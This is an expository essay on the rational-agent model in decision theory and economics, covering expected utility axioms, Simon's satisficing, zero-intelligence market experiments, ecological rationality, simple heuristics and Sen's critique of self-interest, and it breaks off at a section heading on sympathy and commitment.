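# Rational Autonomy in Decision Theory and Economics, and Its Ecological and Relational Critics

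## What decision theory and economics assume about an agent (1944 to 1954)

Rational autonomy is the idea that an agent governs itself by choosing consistently according to its own preferences. It underlies decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty) and most of modern economics. In this view, an agent already knows what it wants when it faces a problem, ranks the acts open to it, and takes the best one.

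Ecological critics reply that choosing well depends on surroundings the model leaves out, both the structure of the task and the natural systems that support people. Relational critics reply that other people form and sustain a person's preferences, and even her capacity to choose. The dispute now extends to artificial agents, which engineers often base on the same model.

The modern version of this agent developed over about ten years. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, showed how a person's choices between gambles can give a numerical measure of what she wants. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the forerunner of his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a society could choose as consistently as one person. The statistician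 Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to choices where nobody knows the odds.

### Preference and the axioms

Savage defined a preference as a disposition to choose, rather than a kind of liking, as in ordinary speech. A person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when she had to take one of the two. He thought it important to test preferences by decisions rather than by answers to introspective questions. But he saw that a person who is indifferent between two acts will still pick one, so he proposed adding a tiny bonus to one of them to see whether that tips the choice. He admitted that this test requires already knowing what the person counts as a bonus.

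The theory places conditions, or axioms, on these preferences. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
- Continuity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, then some gamble between x and z is better than y, and some other gamble between x and z is worse than y.
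- Independence: if she prefers x to y, she also prefers a gamble that gives x with probability p, and otherwise z, to one that gives y with probability p, and otherwise z.

Arrow used "rational" to mean only that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added conditions on gambles, including continuity. Their theory also includes independence, though not under that name, because they treated equally desirable events as a single utility, which lets either event replace the other inside any gamble.

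Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle beyond logic that people accept so readily, except perhaps the ordering of acts.

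Savage offered the axioms mainly as a way to police his own decisions, and called them a crude and shallow theory of how people behave. If he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as someone whose beliefs contradict each other, and on reflection he would give up one of the three preferences. He admitted that he had no real answer to a person who felt no such discomfort.

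Completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two things or finds them equally desirable, is the axiom its proponents doubted most. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may be unable to make such a comparison, and they left how often this happens as a question of fact. They noted that without completeness, utility becomes a many-dimensional vector, which is harder to work with. Savage guessed that a theory with gaps in the ranking would lose much power and gain little realism. These reasons for keeping the axiom are mostly about convenience, and they do not show that someone who cannot rank two careers is making a mistake.

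### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then one can attach numbers to her options so that the numbers reproduce her choices. The numbers are called utilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

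EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A version of their own example about drinks shows how the theorem works. Someone prefers tea (A) to coffee (B), and coffee to milk (C). She can choose either coffee for certain or a glass that holds tea with some probability and otherwise milk. She takes the coffee when the chance of tea is low and the glass when it is high. She is indifferent at, say, a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk. If the utility of tea is set at 1 and that of milk at 0, the utility of coffee is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

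That one number predicts further choices. Take a gamble with a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of coffee. By independence, we can replace the coffee with the gamble she ranks equal to it. This gives a gamble between tea and milk with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of tea, so she should prefer the original gamble to an 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of milk. The general proof works the same way when there is a best and a worst outcome. By continuity, the agent ranks each outcome equal to some gamble between the best and the worst. By independence, we can substitute those gambles for the outcomes, and the agent then picks whichever option gives the higher chance of the best outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put their full proof in an appendix to the second edition.

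The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 20 and adding 50 gives tea, coffee and milk scores of 70, 64 and 50, and the predictions stay the same. Only the ratios between differences are fixed, so the step from milk to coffee is still 70% of the step from milk to tea, but it makes no sense to call coffee 70% as good as tea. No one can compare this woman's 0.7 with her neighbour's either, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people.

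The theorem derives utility numbers from the agent's choices, so the agent need not calculate anything or feel anything in proportion to the numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". A person may enjoy or dread a gamble apart from what she might win, but they accepted that their axioms leave no consistent way to express a separate utility of gambling.

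They also treated probabilities as known long-run frequencies. Savage dropped that assumption. He began with states of the world (full descriptions of whatever the person is uncertain about), consequences (anything that may happen to the person), and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet, and using the saucer gives the same omelet plus a saucer to wash. If it is rotten, breaking it into the bowl leaves no omelet, while using the saucer saves the other five eggs.

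Savage derived the agent's beliefs from preferences among such acts. According to *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), the goal of his enterprise was his representation theorem, which shows that preferences that satisfy his postulates determine a probability distribution over the states. They also determine a utility function, as *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on LessWrong, explains. The cook who obeys the postulates thus behaves as if he had a definite degree of belief that the egg is rotten and chose the act with the highest expected utility.

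### What the number leaves open

Coffee could have a utility of 0.7 for three different people. One likes tea because her family drank it, or because she saw an advertisement for it. Another is ordering for a guest and cares only about what the guest will enjoy. The third has a condition that tea makes worse, and her doctor has told her to drink milk. All three make the same choices among the drinks, so the theorem assigns them the same utilities.

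The number 0.7 therefore does not indicate where a preference came from, whom it concerns, or whether it is good for the person who has it. Reading 0.7 as a measure of the drinker's own welfare adds an assumption that is not in the mathematics.

### When other people choose too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that maximizing utility was enough to explain Robinson Crusoe's economic behavior, but not behavior in a market. Alone on his island, Crusoe controls every variable that affects his satisfaction, except for things like the weather, to which he can assign probabilities. A market participant tries to maximize a result that also depends on what others do, and she cannot assign probabilities to their actions in the same way, because they are reasoning about her too. The theory of games was meant to solve this problem.

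The solution that economists now use most came from the mathematician John Nash in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player either cooperates with the other (by staying silent) or defects (by informing). The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

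| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A player who is unsure what the other will do still does better by defecting, because if the other cooperates with probability q, defecting yields 1 + 4q on average and cooperating yields 3q. So both defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

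The payoffs are utilities, which already include whatever each player cares about, so selfishness does not explain this result. Suppose instead that the figures are dollars and that each player cares only about the total paid to both. Against a cooperator, cooperating produces a total of $6 and defecting produces $5. Against a defector, cooperating produces $5 and defecting produces $2. Both players therefore cooperate, and both obey the same axioms as before. The figures in the table are the same, but the utilities are different, so this is a different game.

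### The six assumptions

Rational autonomy combines six assumptions. Only one of them, coherence, comes from the axioms themselves. It requires the agent's preferences to satisfy conditions such as completeness and transitivity.

Coherence is a property of whoever does the ranking, and Savage allowed that the "person" in his theory might be a family, a corporation or a nation. But Arrow showed that majority rule can give a group incoherent preferences even when each member's preferences are coherent. If one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

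Theorists make three more assumptions when they set up a decision problem. The first is that preferences are given, meaning that theorists treat them as fixed and do not explain where they come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew the objection that imitation, advertising and custom shape what people want. They agreed that these factors make a great difference, but left them out because they doubted that they change the formal process of maximizing. In a passage from his 1951 book, quoted on the site Quotewise, Arrow likewise took individual values as data that the decision process cannot alter, and called this the standard view in economics. He added that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all called the assumption unreal. Economists knew of these objections and made the assumption anyway to keep the problem tractable.

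Individual choice is the assumption that each agent asks only what it should do itself and treats the others' actions as outside its control. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, neither player asks what the two of them should do together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought coalitions were decisive throughout game theory, so the dilemma's assumption that players choose alone comes more from Nash than from them.

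Separation from the environment means that the agent stands outside the world it chooses about and affects it only through the modelled outcomes. In Savage's example, an egg is good or rotten before the cook touches it, and nothing the cook does changes that. Savage even suggested that one might call consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". The agent's reasoning is not part of that world either, and takes no time or effort. As Savage remarked, a fully logical person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can decide, so he would know every digit of pi.

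Economists often add the remaining two assumptions, but the axioms do not require them. Self-interest means that the agent cares only about its own outcomes. Savage's consequences may include the well-being of others, the approval of friends or the will of God, and Arrow let people rank social states by any standard they like, including equality of income. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, however, assumed for simplicity that everyone in the economy pursues money.

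In a survey of the economists' agent, Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde (2019), in *A Critical Review of Homo Economicus from Five Approaches*, list self-interest as the first of its five features, and preferences given from outside as the last. They note that economists can fit charity into the scheme by supposing that the giver wants to feel noble. Stretched that far, self-interest excludes almost nothing, and the narrower definition is the one worth testing. (Amartya Sen later questioned whether a single ordering can represent both a person's interests and her commitments.)

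Authority of preference means that what a person prefers settles what is good for that person, for purposes of policy. Arrow traced the idea to the utilitarians, whose psychology of pleasure implied that each individual's good was identical with his desires. Welfare economists rely on it whenever they call someone "better off" because she has got what she prefers. But Arrow held that deciding which preferences matter for policy is a value judgment. A man may dislike the factory smoke that ruins his grounds and also detest the existence of heathenism in Central Africa, and the two preferences are formally alike. Similarly, if a woman prefers tea but her doctor forbids it, saying that tea is better for her because she prefers it is an ethical claim that no axiom about consistency supports.

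### Three senses of autonomy

Philosophers had used the word "autonomy" for something different. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself a law that any rational being could will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Kant counted inclinations and feelings as external to this process, and called it heteronomy, or rule from outside, when they determine what a person does. Decision theory makes no such distinction, so a taste for tea enters an agent's ranking on the same terms as a moral conviction. An agent who only ever acts on her strongest inclination can therefore satisfy every axiom without being autonomous in Kant's sense.

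Personal autonomy is closer to rational autonomy, because it concerns how someone runs her own life and need not involve a moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions for it. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. The axioms overlap at least partly with the competency conditions but include no authenticity condition.

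A smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke can still have a complete and transitive ranking, always preferring a cigarette to chewing gum and gum to nothing. On the account that Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed in the 1970s, her smoking is not autonomous, because she does not endorse the desire that moves her.

Their account has difficulties too. A hypnotist might have implanted the endorsement, and if every endorsement needs a further one, the series never ends. Later accounts of relational autonomy respond partly to such worries. They hold that self-government depends on social relations, either causally or by definition. Still, the smoker shows how little the words "its own" mean in the definition of rational autonomy, where a preference belongs to the agent simply because it is the one that represents her choices.

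### Two meanings of "ecological"

In psychology and decision research, ecological rationality is the view that a decision rule is rational when it works well in the environment where people use it. Savage left room for such a view. He wrote that his theory, taken to its extreme, would require a person to choose one policy for her whole life now, in every detail, which he called "utterly ridiculous". In his view, people have to apply the theory to simplified decision problems, which he called small worlds, such as the cook's problem with two states and three acts. He could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world well, and suspected that doing so depends on judgment and experience.

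In ecological economics, "ecological" refers to dependence on nature. Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde say the field considers human existence as part of an ecosystem. The criticism here is of how von Neumann and Morgenstern treated Crusoe's island, as the "unalterable physical background" of his choices. A fisher who takes more than the stock can replace alters that background, for herself and for everyone else who fishes there. The two ecological criticisms are independent, because a quick rule for deciding how much to catch may suit the fish market very well and still run down the stock.

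## Rationality as a fit between rules and surroundings (from 1955)

Savage had conceded that people have to apply his theory to simplified problems. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also worked in economics and psychology, studied how they simplify. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace "economic man" with an organism limited to the information and computing power that real organisms have. Economists now call this approach bounded rationality.

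Simon saw no evidence that people can or do rank every outcome and work out the probabilities in complex situations. He allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, but he thought it reasonable to look for a different process.

Simon also changed where the agent ends and its environment begins. He counted the limits on how fast an animal can move and how fast it can calculate among the fixed facts of a decision problem, so part of "the environment" may lie inside the organism's skin. This departs from the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment, which treats reasoning as effortless and instantaneous.

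### Satisficing

Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who treats $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon defended dividing prices this way against the objection that it misdescribes what the man wants, since he would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. The offers may come one at a time, in which case the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000, so he never compares the two.

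Simon called this procedure satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level (the lowest result that would satisfy her), examines her options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. A chess player who satisfices looks for a good move without checking whether a better one exists. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each side, in the middle of a game. When he tried searching for clearly won positions in two such games, fewer than 100 sequences had to be examined.

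Satisficing also works when the agent's preferences are incomplete. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common measure for them. She can set a minimum, or aspiration level, for each and accept a job that meets all four, without deciding how much salary would make up for a bad climate. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes this idea for comparing portfolios of projects. A higher-ranked portfolio is more likely to reach all the aspiration levels together, and a tolerance parameter allows for some imprecision around them.

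A drawback of satisficing is that the order of the options affects the choice. If two jobs pass every test, the applicant takes whichever she looked at first, so reordering the list can change her choice in a way that no fixed ranking of the jobs predicts. Sometimes the surroundings remove this problem. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) models an agent on something like an online platform and finds that a rich enough environment lets a simple procedure achieve a complex goal. For example, a satisficing shopper who wants the cheapest laptop with enough memory can filter by memory, sort by price and take the first result, which is the same laptop an optimizer would have bought.

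Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she does not, which makes it likely that she will eventually find something acceptable. But a seller who receives only low offers will come to regard a low price as satisfactory, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that he did well. Simon also noted that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some, which means that such preferences depend on experience and are not simply given at the start.

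### An organism looking for food

The 1955 paper dealt with the organism, and Simon left its surroundings for a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). There he imagined an organism that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths. Four quantities describe its situation:

- p is the share of branch points that have food. Simon set it at 1 in 10,000.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point, which he set at 10.
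- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, which he set at 3.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. He set H − v at 100, which leaves it 100 moves for searching and enough strength to reach any food it sees.

Each move brings about dᵛ = 10³ = 1,000 new branch points into view. In 100 moves the organism therefore sees 100,000 points, and it starves only if none of them has food:

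Probability of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ) = 0.9999^100,000

The sighted organism's risk of starving is about 1 in 22,000. An organism that wandered blindly would check only the 100 points it stepped on and would have about a 1% chance of finding food in time. If the sighted organism could search for 133 moves instead of 100, its risk of starving would fall to about 1 in 600,000. If it could see four moves ahead instead of three, the risk would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

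The organism needs only very simple mechanisms to do this. It rests when full, wanders at random when hungry, and walks to the first food it sees. It does not estimate probabilities or compare one heap of food with another. The same paper also covered organisms with several needs. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, Simon described the model as one of an organism that meets many needs at a satisfactory level and survives. Such an organism can look for water when thirsty and food when hungry, so it needs no utility function to set how much water is worth a given amount of food.

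However, the rule works only because the maze has enough food. If food were ten times scarcer, with p at 1 in 100,000, the same organism following the same rule would starve about 37% of the time. Whether the rule is good therefore depends on the environment. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a teaching simulation loosely based on the paper, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are rare.

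Simon later made the point more generally with the example of an ant crossing a beach, in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant's path home is irregular and hard to describe because the ant climbs around dunes and pebbles. The complexity comes mostly from the beach, but someone who saw only the path could easily credit the ant with a complicated plan.

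### Markets with random traders

If an organism's surroundings can reduce the reasoning it needs to do, perhaps a market can do the same for a trader. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) by replacing human traders with programs that made random offers.

The programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. A trade occurs when a seller asks for no more than the highest current bid or a buyer bids at least the lowest current ask, and it takes place at the price of the earlier offer. The experimenters assigned each buyer a value for the good and each seller a cost, and each trader had access only to its own.

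Suppose the good is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $6. The buyer bids $7, and the seller then asks $6.50. They trade at $7, so the buyer gains $3 and the seller gains $1. Their total gain would be $4 at any price, because the price only divides the gain between them. The efficiency of a market is its traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total available.

Gode and Sunder used two kinds of random trader. The constrained ones could not trade at a loss, so the buyer above could never bid more than $10 and the seller could never ask less than $6. The unconstrained ones could offer anything in the range. A buyer who values the good at $3 might bid $15 and buy it at that price from a seller whose cost is $12. The buyer loses $12 and the seller gains $3, so the trade destroys $9 of value.

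A third group consisted of human traders with the same values and costs. Across the five markets, average efficiency ranged from about 90% to 100% for the humans, from about 97% to nearly 100% for the constrained programs, and from about 49% to 90% for the unconstrained programs. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Teachers can repeat the comparison in class with SERC's *Zero-Intelligence Trading in Markets*, whose notes also report that random traders reach efficiency similar to people's.

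#### Whether the constraint belongs to the market

Gode and Sunder called their restriction a budget constraint and treated it as a discipline that the market imposes. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, which began as a 2007 working paper, reply that no market imposes it. If a buyer arrives with $20, the organizers have good reason to stop her from bidding $25, because she could not pay. They have no reason to stop her from bidding $12 for something that is worth $10 to her, and they do not know that it is worth $10. To enforce such a rule, they would have to interrogate her about her values, search her for extra cash and confiscate what they found. (A laboratory is a special case, since the experimenter assigned the values and could enforce the rule.)

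Gjerstad and Shachat prove that the constraint is equivalent to what game theorists call individual rationality: an agent attempts only trades that leave her at least as well off as before. The constrained random programs therefore had some rational choice built into them. They reached efficient outcomes and the unconstrained programs did not, so traders' behavior matters, which is nearly the opposite of what Gode and Sunder concluded.

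Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their constrained markets converged towards equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices spread within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for simulated constrained programs, 1.70 for people in the later periods of their sessions, and 1.74 for simulated traders who used past bids and asks to judge which offers others would accept. So stable prices seem to need some learning, though much less than full strategic calculation.

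Paola Tubaro reached a related conclusion in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009), finding that the constrained traders improve their utility without maximizing it and still produce demand that falls as the price rises and supply that rises with it. For example, a buyer who bids at random between $0 and $10 will bid at least $4 in 60% of cases but at least $8 in only 20%, so fewer buyers will pay a higher price, even though none of them has calculated anything. Tubaro added that traders would need further cognitive skills without some of the model's simplifying assumptions.

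A weaker version of the original claim still holds despite these objections. Refusing to trade at a loss does not guarantee an efficient result. Suppose two buyers value a good at $10 and $5, and two sellers have costs of $3 and $8. The largest possible gain is $7, from a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $3 seller. But the $10 buyer might buy from the $8 seller, and the $5 buyer from the $3 seller. Nobody trades at a loss, but the total gain is only $4, 57% of the maximum. The double auction makes this less likely, because the $5 buyer cannot outbid a bid of $6 and the $8 seller cannot undercut an ask of $7.

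Gjerstad and Shachat say that individual rationality is necessary and sufficient for efficiency, and cite a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter (1975). It shows that if people keep making random proposals that would not leave them worse off, they eventually reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. In the example, the $5 buyer would sell the good on to the $8 seller, which adds the missing $3. But people must be able to keep trading, which is also a feature of the institution. When Edward Chamberlin (1948) had people meet at random and bargain in pairs, they obtained only a fraction of the available gains. Vernon Smith (1962) used a double auction over several trading periods, and his participants came close to the maximum.

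So the market does not make up for traders who will accept any loss. When traders refuse losses, a good auction achieves most of the available gains without anyone looking for the best price. Marco LiCalzi and colleagues (2011) adopt roughly this reading. They assume individual rationality and use "zero intelligence" only for random behavior within that limit.

### Smith's two kinds of rationality

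In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (published in 2003), Smith drew a wider lesson from his experiments. Constructivist rationality is deliberate reasoning, by which a person works out the best act or a planner designs an institution. Ecological rationality is the order in practices, norms and market rules that emerged from people's interactions without an overall design. Smith took the contrast largely from Friedrich Hayek, who had asked how markets coordinate knowledge that no single person has. In a double auction, prices approach equilibrium even though no trader knows the equilibrium price.

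In Smith's view, people use deliberate reasoning to invent new rules, and experience then selects among them. *Ecologically Rational Agency* applies this distinction to computerized agents. It criticizes artificial intelligence for concentrating on constructivist methods such as game theory and logic, although humans reason this way in only a tiny proportion of their decisions.

A practice's survival is limited evidence in its favor. It may have survived because it benefits the people with the power to keep it, or because it suited conditions that have since changed. Market efficiency is a narrow test, because it counts only the gains of those who trade. The theorem of Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter also excludes externalities (effects on third parties).

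### Why a simple rule can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues apply the term "ecological rationality" to the rules individuals use. Simon had defended simple rules mainly because people cannot compute the best answer. Gigerenzer goes further and claims that a simple rule can give better answers than a complex one even when computing power is unlimited.

His argument, which he and Henry Brighton set out in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), relies on a result from statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

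Expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the randomness that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit many patterns, so it has little bias, but it also fits accidents in the data, which gives it high variance.

Suppose a bakery sells 52 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the owner always forecasts 50, her forecast has a bias of 2 and no variance, so it adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error from daily variation in sales. If she instead forecasts the average of her past n days of sales, she adds no bias but a variance of 100/n. After 10 days that variance is 10, so the fixed forecast is more accurate. The average becomes as accurate only after 25 days.

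Tests on real data give similar results. Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which city has more people. The user checks one clue at a time, beginning with the most reliable (whether the city is a national capital, say), and decides on the first clue that separates the two. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 data sets. Regression did better on the data used to fit the two methods, with 77% correct against 75%, but take-the-best did better on new data, with 71% against 68%. The difference is small, but take-the-best used only about a third of the clues.

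### Dividing money equally

Investment is a harder test, because economists have had a theory of the best portfolio since Harry Markowitz's work in 1952. An investor who follows it estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then computes the mix with the best balance of return and risk. The simple alternative, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally among the N assets.

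In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The datasets included US sector and industry portfolios, the stock indexes of eight countries, and portfolios of US companies grouped by size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Several of the models were designed to reduce estimation error. The researchers typically fitted each model to the previous ten years of data to set a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

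None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N. One of the measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For the US sector portfolios, the standard optimizing rule would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.38 if the investor had known the averages and covariances of the whole period in advance. With estimates from past data, its ratio was about 0.08, while that of 1/N was about 0.19.

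The optimizer had too many quantities to estimate. With 25 assets, it needs 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, each estimated with some error. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal calculated that, for values typical of the US stock market, the optimizer would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The market is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Equal shares are biased, as the forecast of 50 loaves was, but they have no variance because they don't depend on the data.

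Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, objected that the comparison gave the optimizers poor inputs. They argued that average returns over a few recent years are often implausible as forecasts, and that no sensible investor would rely on them. When they used simple estimates based on longer histories, optimized portfolios usually did better than equal division. The earlier result is therefore limited to one way of forming expectations, though a common one. Their defense also implies that optimizing requires good judgment about inputs, which the theory of the optimal portfolio does not supply.

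A weakness of equal division is that the result depends on which funds are offered. If a pension plan offers one stock fund and one bond fund, the rule puts 50% into stocks. With five stock funds and one bond fund, it puts 83% into stocks, even if the saver's wishes and the economy are the same. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (2001) found that the mix of funds offered in American retirement plans influenced how much savers put into stocks. A saver who uses 1/N therefore leaves part of her decision to whoever chose the funds.

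### Is choosing a rule just more optimization?

Defenders of the standard model can accept all these results. They say the best policy allows for scarce data and the time calculation takes, and a person who uses a simple rule because it suits her environment is optimizing at a higher level. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a long debate over whether satisficers act optimally with limited resources or whether optimization is the wrong concept altogether. It offers one model of the first view, in which an agent draws options at random until her resources run out and keeps the best. If the values of options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one draw averages 50, the best of four averages 80, and the best of nine averages 90. An observer can describe how her choices improve as her resources grow.

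Simon anticipated this defence and worked out an example in an appendix to the 1955 paper. The house seller can choose his acceptance price optimally if he knows the probabilities of future offers. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell by the third day. On day three he will take anything, which gives him $15,000 on average. On day two he should refuse anything below $15,000, so his expected price at the start of that day is 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250. On day one he should therefore refuse anything below $16,250.

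Simon then pointed out that this calculation requires the seller to know virtually the whole probability distribution of offers for every later day. Once he has an acceptance price, he needs none of that information to use it. A seller who lacks the information can start with a high price, see what offers come in, and adjust it until he gets an offer he accepts. Simon thought that people can adjust this way and find it good enough in a wide range of practical situations.

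The reply gets stronger under deep uncertainty, when a person cannot list the possible outcomes or attach probabilities to them. To decide how long to search for a better rule, she would have to know how much time and effort the search will take and what it is likely to find, and working that out is another decision that takes time and effort. At some point she has to stop without having shown that stopping there was optimal. Simon once gave students and friends a problem whose payoff depended heavily on an event with an unknown probability. Many refused to choose from the given options and tried to invent new ones whose payoffs depended less on the event.

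A follower of Savage could answer that anyone with coherent preferences has implicit probabilities for everything, so an optimum relative to her beliefs always exists. But Savage derived those probabilities from a complete ranking of acts, which Simon says people lack. One could still find some set of beliefs and costs that makes any given choice optimal after the fact, but this would not help predict what people choose.

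The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Simon agreed that calling one procedure more rational than another usually requires a broader standard that covers both. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal used such a standard, the Sharpe ratio, to rank portfolios. Optimization in that sense is a good tool for a researcher who has the data and can compare rules afterwards, but it gives no way to choose to an investor who has to pick a rule beforehand.

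### Where simple rules fail

The bakery example also shows when a simple rule does badly. If the shop sold an average of 70 loaves a day, a fixed forecast of 50 would add a squared bias of 20² = 400 to the noise. Forecasting from a single day's sales would be better, because it would add a variance of 100. Simple rules do worse than flexible ones when their built-in assumption is far from the truth. They also do worse when the environment is stable and data are plentiful, because variance is then small and the difference in error comes mainly from bias.

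Ignoring information may not be the best policy even where it beats using all of it. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018) that take-the-best and similar rules are mathematically equivalent to a statistical method whose prior assumptions are so strong that the data cannot change them. Ordinary regression, which has no such assumptions, is at the other end of the same scale. In all their simulations, a method between the two extremes did best. The baker's forecasts show why. After 25 days, the fixed guess and the average of past sales each add an error of 4. Their midpoint has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so it adds an error of only 2. Gigerenzer's case against complex methods is therefore partly a case against using them without sensible prior assumptions.

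However, thinking uses resources even when it improves the choice. In *How smart should a forager be?*, Uttam Bhat and Sidney Redner (2022) modelled a forager that burns more energy per step the more intelligent it is. If it is too intelligent, it risks starving because its search uses so much energy, and it lives longest at an intermediate level of intelligence. The best amount of calculation thus depends on the environment too.

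Other people react to a decision-maker's rule, unlike the food in both foraging models. If buyers learn that Simon's seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, none of them has any reason to offer $25,000.

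## Other people in the agent's choices (from 1977)

The buyers who take advantage of Simon's seller affect him only through the prices they offer. Most economic models likewise treat other people as part of what an agent can get, not as people she might care about or owe something to. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objected that a person who used one consistent preference ranking for every purpose would be something of a fool.

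### Why economists assumed self-interest

Sen began with the economist Francis Edgeworth, whose first principle of economics, stated in 1881, was that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth considered the people around him impure egoists with some concern for the general good, but he thought the principle accurate enough for war and trade. Sen replied that even if people do not behave as utilitarians, they need not be egoists, because families, friends, local communities and classes also have claims on them. For example, a wage negotiator who holds out for her whole union is neither an egoist nor a utilitarian.

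Later economists had a reason to keep the assumption of self-interest even if it was false. In a 1971 book on general equilibrium, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn asked whether an economy of self-interested people could produce an orderly result, and that question has an answer even if nobody is purely self-interested. Edgeworth had shown that, under certain conditions, no group in a competitive market could do better by trading only among themselves. Sen pointed out that this guarantees little, because someone who brings almost nothing to the market may leave it just as poor.

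Other economists made self-interest true by definition. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from 1938, a person who takes x when she could have had y counts as preferring x, and x gets the higher utility. A miser and a saint then both maximize their own utility, as long as each is consistent. Sen called this "definitional egoism". It still rules out inconsistent choices, but he noted that these are hard to detect. If a diner orders fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday, she may be inconsistent, her taste may have changed, or she may like variety. Sen also objected that choices are not the only evidence of what people want, and that a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration.

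### Sympathy and commitment

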